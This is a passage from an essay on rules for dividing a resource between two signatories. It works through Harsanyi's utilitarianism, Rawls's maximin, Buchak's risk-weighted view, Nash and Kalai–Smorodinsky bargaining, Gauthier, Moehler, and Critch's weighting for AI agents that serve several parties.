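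Another objection concerns the Pareto condition. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argued that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. If A is sure that the next decade will be wet and B is sure that it will be dry, both may favour a contract that pays A in wet years and B in dry ones. They agree only because at least one is wrong about the weather. Signatories who expect very different futures may reach many such agreements.

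### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Utilitarians want to maximise welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, whereas the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences among gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think the two were the same quantity.

A's utilities put half the resource exactly halfway between nothing and all of it, because they reflect which gambles A would take. But A may simply enjoy gambling, and half the resource may do A much more than half as much good as all of it would. Expected utility theory does not rule this out.

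The difference between welfare and utility can change how the resource is divided. Suppose each signatory's welfare is the square root of its utility, so that A's welfare is 10√x and B's is about 6.3√(1 − x). Both still prefer more of the resource to less and make the same choices among gambles. Total utility is highest when A takes everything, but total welfare is highest when A takes five sevenths. A utilitarian who cared about welfare in this sense would therefore reject Harsanyi's answer.

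Sen agreed that these utilities were useful for predicting choices under uncertainty, but denied that we must use them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to choose policies exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to call the quantity welfare, a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that this reply missed Sen's point, but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She compares asking how much better one life is than another with asking whether one cube is twice as big as another, which has no definite answer until somebody specifies whether "big" refers to the cube's sides, faces or volume. Before decision theory, she argues, people could say that one life was better than another, but the word "well-being" did not settle how to measure the size of the difference. On this view Harsanyi made a vague term more precise, and his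 critics are wrong to assume that the term already referred to an exact quantity.

Greaves also gives a reason for preferring Harsanyi's measure. It comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it has some connection with how much a change matters. Another method might count the distinguishable steps between two states of feeling, but changes with the same number of steps could differ greatly in importance. She presents her conclusion about the meaning of the word as tentative.

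According to Daskal, other defenders have tried different solutions. The philosopher John Broome answered the objection directly, and Weymark himself suggested that Harsanyi's argument might work with an account of welfare not based on preferences.

Greaves's defence works better for a theory of ethics than for an agreement. Signatories who exist to protect habitats or build houses may not have welfare at all, so they need not settle what the word means. But they have to decide whether their attitudes to risk should affect their shares. Suppose B becomes more cautious, so that its utility is 40√(1 − x) instead of 40(1 − x). B's utility is still 0 with nothing and 40 with the whole resource, but the total is now highest when B has 4 per cent of the resource. B gets a share because it dislikes gambling, and A could reasonably ask why that should matter.

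### Why A takes everything

With the original utilities, the observer has an even chance of being each signatory, so the average is:

W = ½ × 100x + ½ × 40(1 − x) = 20 + 30x

Average utility rises with every slice that moves from B to A, so the observer chooses x = 1. A gets 100 units of utility and B gets 0, for an average of 50. The average would be 35 with equal shares and 22 with no agreement.

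Like the calculations for Rawls, this one leaves out what the signatories would get on their own. B would have 4 without an agreement but gets 0 by taking part. The observer still chooses this division, because an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth more to them than what any other division offers.

The result is this extreme because every slice gives the same benefit as the last. When people benefit less from each additional slice, moving resources from someone who has a lot to someone who has little usually raises the total benefit. Utilitarians often use this to argue for a fairly equal distribution of income. This argument offers less protection to a signatory whose rival can always put more resources to equally good use.

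### Changing the scale

Now multiply B's utilities by five. They become 200(1 − x), which leaves B's preferences as they were, but the average becomes:

W = ½ × 100x + ½ × 200(1 − x) = 100 − 50x

This falls as A's share rises, so the observer now gives the whole resource to B. The switch happens when the multiplier passes 2.5, and at exactly 2.5 all divisions have the same average.

Applying this test to the rules discussed so far shows which of them depend on interpersonal comparisons.

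| Rule | A's share with the original utilities | A's share after multiplying B's utilities by five |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 1 | 0 |
| Highest minimum utility | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| Equal shares of the resource | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Averaging is the most sensitive to scale, but both rules that use utilities need a common one. Scaling up B's utilities helps B when the parties maximise the average and hurts B when they raise the minimum. If the signatories report their own utilities, B would therefore want to exaggerate its benefits under Harsanyi's rule and understate them under maximin. Hiding the modelled parties' identities does not solve this, since the real signatories know who they are when they submit the numbers.

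Relative utilitarianism avoids relying on self-reports by setting each party's worst possible outcome to 0 and their best to 1. A's utility then becomes *x* and B's becomes 1 − *x*, so the total is always 1 and every division ties. In cases where the totals do differ, adding an outcome that is very good or very bad for one party can change which option ranks highest, because it stretches that party's scale.

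The designer could instead ask outside judges to compare the benefits. The judges could probably agree that a month's food does more for a starving person than for a well-fed one. They would have less basis for comparing a restored forest with a new housing estate. Their comparison would then settle most of what the signatories had hoped to learn from the deliberation.

### The dispute with Rawls

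Harsanyi (1975) reviewed *A Theory of Justice* in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* and argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. One of his examples was air travel. The worst possible result of a flight is a fatal crash, so someone who looked only at worst cases would refuse to fly, no matter how small the risk or how good the reason for going.

He also objected on moral grounds that Rawls's theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anybody who was at all fortunate, whether in wealth, health or talent. A health service that applied maximin strictly, for instance, would spend its entire budget on its sickest patient as long as the last pound did that patient any good, even if the money could cure thousands of others.

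Rawls defended maximin only under the special conditions of the original position, so the air-travel example does not refute him. But it does count against using maximin where those conditions largely do not hold, as in the two-signatory example.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed mainly about the probabilities, which Rawls's veil hides. Harsanyi thought that someone with no information favouring one position over another should treat them as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of indifference. In a footnote, he added that equal probabilities could also express a purely moral principle, that everybody's interests should have the same weight from the start. This second interpretation weakens Rawls's objection, because if 1/*n* is a way of counting each person once, the parties need no evidence about who they are likely to be.

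Hiding the probabilities also seems unnecessary for preventing bias, because the thin veil already keeps observers from favouring themselves. Rawls's other reasons for hiding more are moral ones, not requirements of rational choice.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, concludes that the dispute has no winner. He thinks Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals. According to an online summary of his article, Rawls's ideals were autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's was what Moehler calls impersonality. Harsanyi's observer counts everyone's utility without regard to whose it is, while Rawls wanted terms that people could offer one another as equals. Many commentators have sided with Harsanyi because they see the dispute as a question of how to apply decision theory correctly to the original position.

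If Moehler is right, signatories have to choose a veil by deciding what they want the deliberation to represent, and decision theory cannot settle that for them. They may disagree about it before the deliberation begins. A signatory with a large capacity to benefit, like A, will find the impersonal ideal attractive, while one like B has more reason to insist on reciprocity.

Daskal nevertheless finds a disagreement within decision theory, over the continuity axiom. Suppose somebody prefers outcome P to Q, and Q to R. The axiom implies that they would accept a small enough risk of R for the chance of getting P instead of Q. This seems reasonable for ordinary goods, since people risk being hit by a car when they cross a road to buy a newspaper. A follower of Rawls could say that the axiom fails for basic liberties, because no extra wealth would justify even the smallest risk of losing one's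 freedom of conscience. If so, Harsanyi's theorem would not apply.

Daskal considers this the most natural reply for a Rawlsian, but doubts that it helps much. People who take a painkiller for a headache accept a tiny risk to everything they care about, which suggests that there are few values people would never trade. He argues that rejecting continuity cannot justify the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties. The argument may fit some signatories better than it fits ordinary citizens. A religious body might sincerely refuse any risk of losing a holy site. No ordinary utility function would then represent its preferences, and the observer would have nothing to average.

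### Sacrifice, and an argument that avoids it

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person may sensibly put up with a painful operation to enjoy better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society and let one person's gain make up for another's loss. In the example, they count A's large gain as making up for B getting nothing, even though A's gain is no comfort to B.

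A could arguably make the same complaint about maximin, which leaves it with 28.6 when it could have had 100. Rawls replied that the better-off depend on everyone's cooperation for a satisfactory life, and that the advantages they already enjoy, to which they had no prior claim, are compensation enough. This reply is less convincing when signatories would have something without cooperating. A would have had 40 without B's cooperation, and may well regard that as a prior claim.

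Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, tried to defend utilitarianism without asking anyone to make a sacrifice. He modeled an economy in which people respond to the incentives that each set of principles creates, whereas most arguments about the original position treat it as one person's choice between lotteries. He found that when people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone in the model has greater overall well-being under utilitarian institutions than under Rawls's two principles. In that case, the parties can choose utilitarianism without considering probabilities or their attitude to risk, because it is better for them whoever they turn out to be.

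No rule could beat maximin in this way if maximin directly maximized the well-being of the worst-off person. Rawls's principles can be beaten because they distribute primary goods rather than well-being, and because they put liberty and fair opportunity first. Chung's argument also works only in societies that satisfy its condition on abilities, though he thinks the parties could reasonably assume this from their general knowledge of economics. The argument doesn't apply to the two-signatory example, because the resource there has a fixed size and any division that is better for A is worse for B.

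### A more cautious observer

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers an alternative to both Harsanyi's rule and maximin in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). She keeps Harsanyi's equal chances and common scale of utility but gives the chooser a different attitude to risk. She argues that rational people may care more about the worse cases than expected utility theory allows.

Her example is someone with a dull, secure job, worth 4 units of utility, who could join a risky new company. The company will bring them 1, 4, 6 or 7 units, with probabilities of 20, 50, 29 and 1 per cent. To value this gamble, start with the 1 unit they are sure to get and then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory the weight is simply the probability of getting at least that improvement. Buchak lets people apply a risk function to the probability first. A cautious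 person might square it:

| Benefit | Probability of getting it | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution when the person squares the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A further 3 units | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| A further 2 units | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| A further 1 unit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 4.01 | 3.1001 |

Someone who maximises expected utility would just prefer the new company, while the cautious person would stay put. Maximin is the extreme case of this caution, in which a benefit counts only if it is certain.

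People differ in how much risk they accept, so Buchak needs a way to choose one attitude to risk for everybody behind the veil. She draws on how people decide for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle extremely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might take a chance on heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would accept the risk. She concludes that the person choosing behind the veil should have the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.

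Applied to society, this gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others, but some weight to everyone. Buchak calls the view *relative prioritarianism* and places it between Harsanyi and Rawls. Helping a worse-off person takes priority over helping a better-off person who would gain slightly more, but not over helping one who would gain much more.

With two signatories and equal chances, the value of a division is the lower utility plus *r* times the gap between the two, where *r* is the weight on the better place. Harsanyi's observer uses *r* = 1/2 and a maximin chooser uses *r* = 0. Because both signatories' utilities are straight lines, only two divisions need comparing:

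- If A takes two sevenths, both places are worth about 28.6, so the value is 28.6 whatever *r* is.
- If A takes everything, the lower utility is 0 and the gap is 100, so the value is 100*r*.

These are equal when *r* is 2/7, or about 0.286. Below that, the chooser equalises utilities, as a maximin chooser would, and above it they give everything to A, as Harsanyi would. The cautious person in Buchak's job example squares probabilities, so a probability of one half gives *r* = 1/4 and they would choose the maximin division.

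Buchak's view is a compromise in principle, but it never produces a compromise division here. Moving *r* from 0.28 to 0.29 raises A's share from 2/7 to the whole resource. Buchak grants that it may be impossible to draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution, and signatories with this much at stake would have good reason to argue about where it falls. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, show how much caution people use behind a veil. The division still depends on the common scale. If B's utilities are multiplied by five, a chooser with *r* = 1/4 raises A's share from 2/7 to 2/3, as under maximin.

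The result can change again if the chooser also dislikes not knowing the odds. Chung cites work by H. Orri Stefánsson, who found that this attitude supports a form of egalitarianism. Stefánsson suggested that arguments from the veil may be too sensitive to such modelling choices to settle which view of distribution is right.

### When everyone would prefer something else

In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) raised a different problem for Buchak. When the outcomes themselves are uncertain, her chooser can recommend an option even though every rational individual prefers another.

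An invented case shows how this can happen. Two people, Carla and Dev, both square their probabilities. Under a safe policy, Carla gets 50 and Dev gets 101. Under a risky policy, Dev gets 100 for certain, and Carla has a 70 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise gets nothing. Carla values the risky policy at 0.7² × 100 = 49, so she prefers the safe one. Dev also prefers the safe policy, because 101 is more than 100.

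Behind the veil, the chooser has an even chance of being either of them. The safe policy is worth 50 + 0.5² × 51 = 62.75. Under the risky policy, the chooser gets 100 by being Dev (a 50 per cent chance) or by being Carla and winning (35 per cent), which makes 85 per cent in total. Its value is 0.85² × 100 = 72.25, so the chooser picks it. Because the chooser might be Dev, the bad result looks half as likely as it is for Carla, who would bear it.

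If the individuals also follow expected utility theory, Harsanyi's observer cannot choose an option that all of them consider worse, because the average of their expected utilities rises whenever each of them rises. Buchak's rule might choose such an option, which is a serious weakness for an agreement because signatories would have little reason to accept a procedure that could do this.

### Equal chances of what?

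Weithman accepted most of Buchak's argument for the sake of discussion but attacked her assumption of equal chances. If the parties compare positions by primary goods, as Rawls did, many people will occupy the same position. A party's chance of being poor then depends on how many people are poor. That might be one person in ten under one set of principles and four in ten under another, so the parties need to know the size of every class under every set of principles they consider.

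Weithman argued that nobody could plausibly have all this information. Buchak had replied to this kind of criticism in a 2023 article. She asked readers to suppose that the information was available and argued that it would not make the parties less impartial. Weithman answered that impartiality is not enough. Principles for the basic structure of society are the most fundamental principles of justice, and in his view the ideals behind them rule out giving the parties such information. He allowed that Buchak's approach might suit other questions about distribution.

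An agreement between named signatories is probably one of those questions, since the parties can count the signatories without a theory of society.

The designer still has to decide whether to count signatories or the people they represent. Suppose A is one person and B is a group of three, each of whom gets the utility listed for B. An equal chance of being either signatory still gives everything to A. But an equal chance of being any of the four people means a three-quarters chance of being in B's group, and the average becomes:

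W = ¼ × 100x + ¾ × 40(1 − x) = 30 − 5x

This is highest when x = 0, so B's group takes the whole resource. Signatories that represent many people will want the observer to count people, and those that represent few will want it to count signatories.

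## Bargaining between parties who know who they are

The veiled choosers in the last two sections divided the resource without considering what A and B would each have if there were no agreement. Parties that know whom they represent will take this into account, because each can refuse terms that leave its signatory worse off than it would be without a deal. Any division they agree on must therefore give A at least 40 units of utility and B at least 4, which means A gets between 40% and 90% of the resource.

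### Nash's solution

The standard theory of how they might do so comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom fully knows the other's preferences. He left out their offers and counter-offers. Instead he listed conditions that the result should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions in their modern form, which is roughly this:

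1. No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other (Pareto optimality).
2. If swapping the parties would leave the set of possible utilities unchanged, they get equal utilities (symmetry).
3. Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale makes no difference to what they agree (scale invariance).
4. If the parties would agree on an outcome, and some of the other options then turn out to be impossible, they still agree on it (contraction independence).

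Economists call the resulting rule the Nash bargaining solution. Among the outcomes that neither party would refuse, it selects the one with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For A and B the product is:

(100x − 40) × (40(1 − x) − 4) = (100x − 40)(36 − 40x) = −4000x² + 5200x − 1440

This is largest where its slope, 5200 − 8000x, is zero, so x = 0.65. A gets 65 units of utility and B gets 14.

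The axioms lead to the same answer without multiplying gains. Scale invariance lets us measure A's gain in units of 25 and B's in units of 10. On these scales, each party's gain can range from 0 to 2, and the two gains always add up to 2. The parties' positions are now symmetrical, so the first two axioms require each to gain one unit, which is 25 for A and 10 for B. Contraction independence is needed when the possible gains form a less regular shape. Nash's proof encloses such a shape in a symmetrical one, finds the answer there, and then removes the extra options.

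Each party keeps the share of the resource it would have held without an agreement, four tenths for A and one tenth for B, and they split equally the half that a dispute would have destroyed. When both utilities are linear, A's share is (1 + a − b)/2, where a and b are A's and B's shares without an agreement.

Multiplying B's utilities by five turns them into 200(1 − x) and B's fallback into 20. The product becomes (100x − 40)(180 − 200x), five times its previous value at every x, so it is still largest at x = 0.65. Unlike average utility and maximin, the Nash solution therefore needs no interpersonal comparison. Nobody has to decide whether a restored forest is worth more than a housing estate, and B cannot get a larger share by claiming that any given share does it five times as much good.

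Attitudes to risk still matter. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that is preparing to join the European Union and negotiating the tariff it will charge on the Union's goods. When both sides are neutral about risk, the Nash solution is a tariff halfway along the scale. If the country becomes more cautious, the tariff falls to a third of the way, which suits the Union. Suppose B becomes cautious in the way described earlier, with a utility of 40√(1 − x), and would still hold a tenth of the resource without an agreement. Its share under the Nash solution then falls from 35 to about 32 per cent, whereas Harsanyi's observer gave B more after the same change.

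Designers who adopt the rule also need to know whether they are predicting an outcome or recommending one. Nash put the rule forward as an account of what rational bargainers should expect to get. Kıbrıs contrasts this with using it as a recommendation, like an arbitrator's award. For a recommendation, the calculation above is enough, and nobody has to simulate a negotiation. But a designer who uses the rule as a prediction needs some reason to think that the modelled parties would arrive at 0.65. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, written for the RAND Corporation, tried to supply such a reason by deriving a solution from a model of the negotiation process as well as from axioms.

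### Kalai–Smorodinsky and Gauthier's concessions

The fourth axiom, contraction independence, is the most disputed. If the lost options included the best outcome one party could have hoped for, that party arguably has a weaker claim than before. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced this axiom with the requirement that a party should not lose when the possibilities improve in its favour, and proved that the new set of four axioms also leads to a single rule.

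Their rule first finds the most each party could get in an agreement the other would accept. This is 90 for A, a gain of 50 over its fallback, and 24 for B, a gain of 20. The rule then gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and sets that fraction as high as the resource allows. Here the fraction is one half, so A gains 25 and B gains 10, as under the Nash solution.

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier reached the same division by comparing the parties' concessions. Each party first claims the most it could have, again 90 for A and 24 for B. They cannot both have this, so they must give something up. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its largest possible gain that it gives up. Gauthier's principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

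| A's share | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains | A's concession | B's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 16 | 160 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 10 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 20% | 80% |

The rules agree because the possible utilities lie along a straight line. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that when the possibilities form a triangle, every rule that satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and a weak version of Pareto optimality gives each party at least half of its largest possible gain. Only one division in the example does that, so the rules all select it.

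They separate when the line has a corner in it. Suppose a court forbids A to hold more than 65 per cent of the resource. The Nash solution stays at 0.65, since that division is still available, but A now gets everything it could have hoped for while B still gives up half its possible gain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule A's largest possible gain has fallen from 50 to 25, so the parties solve:

(100x − 40)/25 = (36 − 40x)/20

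This gives x = 17/30, or about 0.57. A gets 56.7 and B gets 17.3, and each receives two thirds of its largest possible gain. With two parties, Gauthier's principle gives the same answer.

The second result seems fairer to B, but it gives the parties a reason to dispute which outcomes are possible, because B gains if the designer rules out divisions that the parties would never have chosen. Signatories who expect such disputes have some reason to prefer Nash's rule.

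### A reason to keep to the terms

Gauthier was more interested in explaining why people should be moral than in predicting bargains. He belonged to the contractarian tradition, which goes back to Hobbes and tries to derive moral principles from each person's own interests. He described justice as a rational disposition to cooperate. Anyone can agree to fair terms and then cheat, so he did not think agreement was enough. He argued that people who keep fair agreements can make them with one another, while known cheaters lose that chance.

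On this view, only a bargain between informed people gives them a reason to comply. Suppose A's representative accepts the maximin division, which gives A 28.6 units of utility. A would have had 40 without a deal, and the fact that someone ignorant of A's position would have accepted less gives A no reason to comply. With a bargain at 0.65, both A and B gain. A party that complains about conceding half its possible gain can also be told that any other division would require someone to concede more.

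The argument is narrower than a full theory of justice. Hardin (2009) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that Gauthier's theory applies only to the surplus from cooperation, which is what people produce together beyond what they could have produced separately. It takes what each party brings to the bargain as given, or leaves it to another part of the theory. In the example, half of the resource is surplus, and the other half goes to the signatories in proportions they do not bargain over.

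Gauthier also moved away from his own rule. Moehler (2010) reports in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* that Gauthier later held that the main task in justifying the rule was to show that it coincides with the Nash solution. Moehler also cites the economist H. Peyton Young's argument that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes inconsistent when more than two parties bargain, which would matter for an agreement with many signatories.

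### A floor for basic needs

Moehler worried that the Nash solution may leave somebody with too little to live on. That person has a reason to take what they need by force, so cooperation may not last when people have to bargain repeatedly. His stabilised Nash bargaining solution first brings everyone up to a minimum standard of living and then divides what remains according to bargaining power. If both parties start below the minimum and the resource is too small to bring them both up to it, the ordinary Nash solution applies. Moehler assumed that the members of a society could agree on the minimum. That would be harder for signatories such as a conservation body and a housing association, which can go bankrupt but cannot starve.

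In a later book, *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler applied the idea to conflicts between people who share no moral ideals and would otherwise turn to violence. He claimed that his principle was the only rational one for them to follow. Signatories with different ultimate values are in a similar position, so a proof of this claim would be valuable here.

In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) built a formal model of the argument and concluded that it fails. In the model, two parties repeatedly face the same conflict over a resource. If they follow the same principle, they divide the resource by it, and otherwise they fight. Moehler had considered only three principles: giving everything to one party, giving everything to the other, and his own. Messina and Wiens added fixed divisions, such as three eighths for one party and five eighths for the other. They found that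 when a fixed division leaves both parties better off than fighting, it is rational for each to follow it if the other does.

The same reasoning applies to A and B. If A is sure that B will insist on equal shares, A does better to accept 50 than to fight and get 40. Every division between 0.4 and 0.9 can be sustained in the same way. Bargaining power may help the parties converge on one division if both see it as a natural focal point, but the others remain rational. Rationality alone therefore does not guarantee the Nash solution, with or without a floor. A designer who models two rational parties without specifying how they make offers cannot be sure they will end up at 0.65.

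Messina and Wiens also questioned whether the stronger party would ever want the floor. In their reconstruction, a party whose fallback is below the floor first receives the difference out of the resource. The parties then divide the rest by the Nash solution, as if the weaker party's fallback were equal to the floor.

Suppose that B needs 20 per cent of the resource and would have 10 per cent without an agreement. With the floor, B first receives the missing 10 per cent, and bargaining over the rest brings its share to 45 per cent. The ordinary Nash solution would have given B 35 per cent, which already covers its needs. Since B would have no reason to fight over that share, A has no reason to give up any of its own to provide the floor.

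If B needs 40 per cent of the resource, the ordinary solution does give it less than it needs. B now receives 30 per cent at the start, and the same method leaves A with 35 per cent. A could have had 40 per cent by fighting, so it will not agree. Messina and Wiens showed that, in their model, this always happens when the ordinary solution fails to meet the weaker party's needs and the stronger party could meet its own by fighting.

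This last result is less secure than the argument about fixed divisions because it counts the shortfall twice, once as a payment and again in B's higher fallback. Moehler wrote of a stabilised starting point for the bargaining, which could mean only that the minimum replaces B's fallback. With a minimum of four tenths, A and B would then each take half of the resource, and A would rather have half than fight for 40 per cent. A would still prefer the ordinary Nash solution, and would accept the minimum only if it believed that B was ready to fight.

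### What a better threat is worth

Under the Nash solution, a party's share depends on what it could get by walking away, so a party can gain by improving that fallback in advance. Suppose A raises its fallback from 40 to 60 before anyone specifies the deliberation. The product becomes (100x − 60)(36 − 40x), which is largest at x = 0.75, so A now gets 75 and B gets 10.

A would have been justified in spending up to 10 units of utility to improve its fallback, even though doing so added nothing to the resource. If B responds by raising its fallback from one tenth of the resource to three tenths, the division returns to 0.65, and both parties have lost whatever they spent.

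A can also gain by lowering B's fallback. Suppose A credibly threatens to ruin B's land if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower B's fallback from 4 to 0 and, because it is expensive, A's from 40 to 35. A's share under the agreement nevertheless rises to 67.5 per cent. Nash's first paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent. A second article, Nash (1953), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which has the same title as the RAND paper, drops this assumption and extends the theory to cases involving threats.

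Rawls objected to the role of what he called "threat advantage" in this kind of bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects threat advantage with Locke's social contract, which leaves only propertied white men with the vote. Locke's parties begin with equal political rights, but a landowner who can pay guards needs an agreement less urgently than the others, and can hold out for a constitution that reserves votes and offices for people with property. The others still prefer this to having no government, so everyone gains compared with the state of nature, as the Nash solution requires.

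Besides hiding such advantages from the parties, Rawls denied that the state of nature was a meaningful starting point. People acquire their abilities, and even their language, by growing up in a society. He therefore saw no sense in asking how much better off someone is than they would have been outside any society. This is a good objection to using a disagreement point for a country's basic institutions. It has less force for an agreement between two companies or states, which existed before the agreement and could carry on without it.

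Contractarians have replied in two ways. Gauthier agreed that threats should not count, but thought a better starting point for bargaining could exclude them without a veil. He rejected both Harsanyi's proposal to start from the parties' threats and the economist James Buchanan's proposal to start from wherever people would end up if they did not cooperate. He instead adapted Robert Nozick's reading of Locke's proviso that people may take land only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under Gauthier's version, nobody may bring to the bargain an advantage they gained by making someone else worse off.

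The proviso can make a large difference. Suppose A has four tenths of the resource and B only one tenth because A won a fight, and each would have held three tenths if they had left each other alone. Under the proviso, their fallbacks are 30 and 12, and the Nash solution divides the resource equally. The proviso also has a practical advantage. If B accepts bad terms only because A has soldiers at the border, B will stop complying when the soldiers leave.

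A and B would have to agree, though, on who made whom worse off. A may call its four tenths the reward for early investment, while B calls them theft. Settling the question takes a moral judgement, and signatories with different values are likely to disagree about it for the same reasons they needed a deliberation. A simpler safeguard would be to fix the fallbacks as they stood on a date before anyone expected a deliberation. This would remove the incentive to build up threats in advance, but it would also preserve any advantages people had seized by then.

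The other reply, which fits Moehler's approach, is that calling a threat unfair has no effect on somebody who does not share the standard of fairness. When the parties have no moral ideals in common, each can still see that an agreement is better for it than a fight. This explains why they might accept unequal terms, but it leaves Rawls's complaint unanswered, since Locke's propertyless majority could have said the same. (Whether a weaker party would sign up to such a procedure is a matter for a later section.)

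### Parties who expect different futures

The calculations so far assume that the parties agree about the facts. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem makes a similar assumption, and its fixed weights stop working when people have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a replacement for those weights. Its examples are two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system and a couple buying a household robot, but the mathematics applies to any agent or institution that acts for several parties.

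Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

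No fixed pair of weights produces the bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. A robot that maximises the weighted sum after seeing the cake gives all of it to Bob when r is below one third, all of it to Alice when r is above two thirds, and half to each when r is in between. The colour can affect the choice only at the two boundary values, where two of these options tie, and even there at least one of the two people does worse than under the bet.

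Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal, by the parties' own expectations, only if at each step it maximises a sum of this form:

w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(observations) × E<sub>A</sub>[u<sub>A</sub>] + w<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>(observations) × E<sub>B</sub>[u<sub>B</sub>]

Here w<sub>A</sub> is A's starting weight, P<sub>A</sub> is the probability A's beliefs gave to the agent's observations so far, and E<sub>A</sub>[u<sub>A</sub>] is A's utility as A would now estimate it. The terms for B are defined the same way. Whoever predicted the observations better gains influence. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot gives Alice the cake. When the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

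The result changes what A and B should agree on. Suppose A thinks a river has an 80 per cent chance of changing course and B thinks the chance is 20 per cent. They could agree that A takes the whole resource if the river moves and B takes it all if the river stays put. By their own estimates, A expects 80 units of utility and B expects 32. Both prefer this to the 65 and 14 they would get from a fixed division at 0.65. The product of their expected gains rises from 250 to 1,120, so the Nash solution selects the bet once bets are possible.

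However, one of them will end up with nothing, and will by then know that its forecast was poor. The bet also has the flaw, described earlier, that Mongin and d'Aspremont found in agreements based on conflicting beliefs. If we treat Alice's and Bob's utilities as comparable, the bet yields a total of 30 whatever the colour of the cake, whereas cutting the cake in half yields 40, so an outsider who wanted the greatest total would never recommend the bet.

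Over a long agreement, the shift in weights can leave one party with almost no influence. Suppose Alice gives each of a series of events a probability of 60 per cent and Bob gives each 30 per cent. Every time such an event occurs, Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles, and after five events it is 32 times as large as it was. Bob loses influence over everything the agent does, including matters unrelated to those events. Critch's theorem implies that ruling this out would give up some of the gain both parties expected when they made the agreement.

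Critch acknowledged that the theorem does not determine the starting weights, and that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other also counts as Pareto optimal. It also does not account for fallbacks, so the parties would still need something like the Nash solution to choose the weights. He noted that a party might exaggerate its fallback to get a higher weight, or misreport its beliefs.

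The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change its own mind as a result. Critch called this assumption critical, and it is especially doubtful in a simulated deliberation. If B has seen evidence that A has not, A should treat B's opinion as information about the river before considering a bet against it. If the modelled parties had time to compare their evidence, they might have little disagreement left to bet on.

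## Bargaining behind a veil: Binmore and Garrabrant

The economist Ken Binmore's model combines bargaining with a veil. The parties negotiate as Nash's do, but without knowing which role each will fill. Binmore explained in *Gauthier and Nash* that he wanted to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest. He kept the original position but dropped maximin, because he thought Rawls had avoided utilitarianism only by rejecting ordinary decision theory.

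### How the parties bargain

Binmore's veil is thin. In Binmore's chapter *Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls* (2008), the parties know everything that the model does not specifically require them to forget. Applied to A and B, the model has four steps:

1. Each signatory has a party behind the veil. Both parties know the two utility functions and what each signatory would have without an agreement, and each acts as if it had an even chance of turning out to be A or B.
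2. Each party compares being A under one division with being B under another. Binmore calls these comparisons *empathetic preferences*. A party that imagines being B uses B's tastes for this purpose. Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a single exchange rate between A's units of utility and B's is enough to describe such preferences.
3. The parties bargain over the division. If they use different exchange rates, they have to negotiate a compromise. If they use the same one, they value every division identically and want the same result.
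4. The veil lifts, and each party learns which signatory it represents.

Binmore writes the exchange rate as the ratio of two positive numbers he calls social indices. Here w<sub>A</sub> is A's index and w<sub>B</sub> is B's. If both are 1, a unit of utility counts the same whoever gets it, as in the earlier calculations.

### Why the result depends on enforcement

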